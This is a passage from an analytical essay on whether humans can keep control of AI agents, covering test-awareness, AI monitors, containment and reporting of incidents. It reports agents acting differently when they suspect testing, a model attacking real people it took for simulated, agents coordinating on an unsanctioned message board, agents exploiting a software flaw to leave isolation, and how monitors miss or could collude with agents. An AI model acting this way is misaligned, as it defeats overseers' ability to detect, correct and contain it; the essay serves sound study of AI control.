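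The missing estimate could matter a great deal. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of cases, always behaves well when it does, and oversteps in 3.1% of cases overall. It would then overstep in about 78% of the cases where it suspects nothing. If suspicion made no difference, that rate would be 3.1%. The 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests, so this is only an illustration, but the published results don't show where in that range the true rate falls.

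A model can also behave worse when it suspects that a situation is simulated. Mythos 5 seems to have attacked real people partly because it took them for simulated ones, so a test might exaggerate how dangerous a model is. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because their training improved or because they recognized the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. This seems right, since an agent that can't reliably tell a simulation from reality is dangerous.

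Tests would be more reassuring if good behavior carried over to new situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that it sometimes does. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehavior to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but not the results of separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

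A model that accepts shutdown in every test might have learned to respect human control, or just what to do in that kind of test. Developers can vary the tests to tell these apart, but they can't safely recreate the situation that matters most, in which an agent really could prevent people from stopping it.

### Overseers that are also AI systems

If people can't watch everything, an AI model can monitor agents for them. According to UK AISI, developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. These monitors don't tire as human reviewers do. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers anticipated.

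A monitor may also share the faults of the model it watches. At an 89% catch rate, one automated check misses 110 of 1,000 dangerous actions. A second, equally good check with unrelated mistakes would reduce that to about 12, but a second copy of the same model might miss nearly all 110 again. If a person reviewed the 110 instead, and caught the same share as Anthropic's testers did of the commands Anthropic's automated check missed, about 104 would remain. A second monitor would therefore catch more than a tired reviewer even if it missed most of the same actions as the first.

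The obvious remedy, using a model from a different developer, may help less than we would hope, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that other developers' models behave similarly. But that finding is about how models act, and two models that are equally willing to attack someone could still differ in how well they recognize an attack.

A monitor could also recognize the problem and let it pass, which would be worse. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on whether AI agents would collude. METR's investigation has since described an unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used to coordinate. This is at most suggestive evidence that a monitor would collude, because those agents were all trying to solve the same kind of test, while a monitor's job is to catch the agent. Some researchers want to build monitors that make predictions but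 don't pursue goals. Such monitors would have less reason to cooperate with an agent.

A person who writes the monitor's rules is not in the loop, and is on the loop only if they also watch the agents and can step in. They still exercise control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, but only over situations they anticipated.

Such a person could notice a sudden change in the number of alerts, a complaint from a customer or a bill for computing that nobody ordered. They would struggle to notice a fault that the monitor shares with the agents. If a new model makes a kind of mistake that the monitor can't recognize, the number of alerts may fall, and the company will probably mistake the drop for an improvement.

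Reading a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed would help somewhat. In the earlier example with 20 agents, the filter lets through about three dangerous actions a day among 28,500 harmless ones. Someone who read 100 of these a day would come across a dangerous one about every 95 days, and would then have to recognize it. Sampling could reveal a recurring fault, but it is nearly useless against an agent that needs to succeed only once.

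### Containing an agent without watching it

Someone who expects people to keep control can accept all of this and still argue that control doesn't require trusting the agent or following its every step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires that an AI system can undermine human control, that it tends to use that ability, and that people deploy it where it has or can gain the necessary access. Removing that access is therefore enough to prevent loss of control, even if the agent is capable and badly misaligned.

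Narayanan and Kapoor favor external limits for much the same reason. Apollo Research recommends starting with such limits because researchers still understand little about which abilities are dangerous. A company would apply least privilege and also consider what else an agent could do with each tool the agent needs.

The incidents partly support this view. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's test setup was connected to the internet by mistake, so neither agent defeated a working barrier. AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. OpenAI did try to isolate its agents but let them reach a service for downloading approved software, and the agents found a previously unknown flaw in it. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has audited nuclear plants, told Booth that this environment was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect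 critical systems from the internet.

The record so far also favors containment. No strict loss of control has happened, though this is almost uninformative, because extinction would leave nobody to record it. None of the incidents described here comes close to Apollo's bounded level either, which is more relevant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates an initial failure from its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and a permanent outcome, and argues that each step needs its own evidence. The 2026 incidents provide good evidence of initial failure but very little evidence about a permanent outcome.

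Denying an agent access to anything important makes it safe, but also prevents it from doing much important work. Stix and colleagues expect economic and military pressure to widen agents' access over time, and they warn that a future system might manipulate people into granting more. An OpenAI employee told Booth that it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". As agents get better at finding flaws, a company has to find them first, and it may not know when it has missed one.

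### What a human presence can and can't do

People are most likely to prevent loss of control before an agent starts work. Decisions about whether to deploy a model, connect it to the internet or let it move money are few, and people have time to consider them. They also come before the agent has the access it would need to resist, so the fifth condition is easy to meet. While the agent is working, a reviewer can still prevent harm that depends on one recognizable, irreversible step, such as a large payment, if the software holds that step until the reviewer has checked it.

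A person in the loop can prevent loss of control only if they want to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that someone might direct an AI system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe people should have less control. Requiring two people to agree would help against a lone saboteur, but not against a management team that has decided to take the risk.

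A person will often be able only to detect harm, not prevent it, when the harm builds up over many harmless-looking steps or takes place over a weekend. Detection is still valuable if there is time to respond, because someone can disconnect systems, cancel passwords and warn other companies. These actions can keep a deviation small or make a bounded loss less severe, but detection is worthless once recovery has become impossible.

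Detecting an incident also helps outsiders only if they hear about it. The state laws that Booth describes require AI companies to report a critical incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI was not legally required to disclose the Hugging Face attack. On November 16, California sued the company over that incident and other alleged attacks. The lawsuit may give developers more reason to look for such incidents or to keep quiet about them.

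A person may miss an agent that behaves well whenever it suspects someone is checking, particularly if the monitor has the same blind spots. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning signs, including scheming and deception. These are worth looking for, but an agent that was good at scheming and deception would show fewer signs than a less skilled one.

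People in the loop may also miss the passive kind of loss, even if every agent is honest. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that being in control includes deciding what one wants, as well as being able to get it. A manager who keeps approving an agent's recommendations could gradually come to rely on it to choose the company's aims too. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such delegation is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still replace the systems and reverse the arrangement. But approval prompts would not show the manager whether people could still do so, because that would depend on what thousands of other companies had already handed over.
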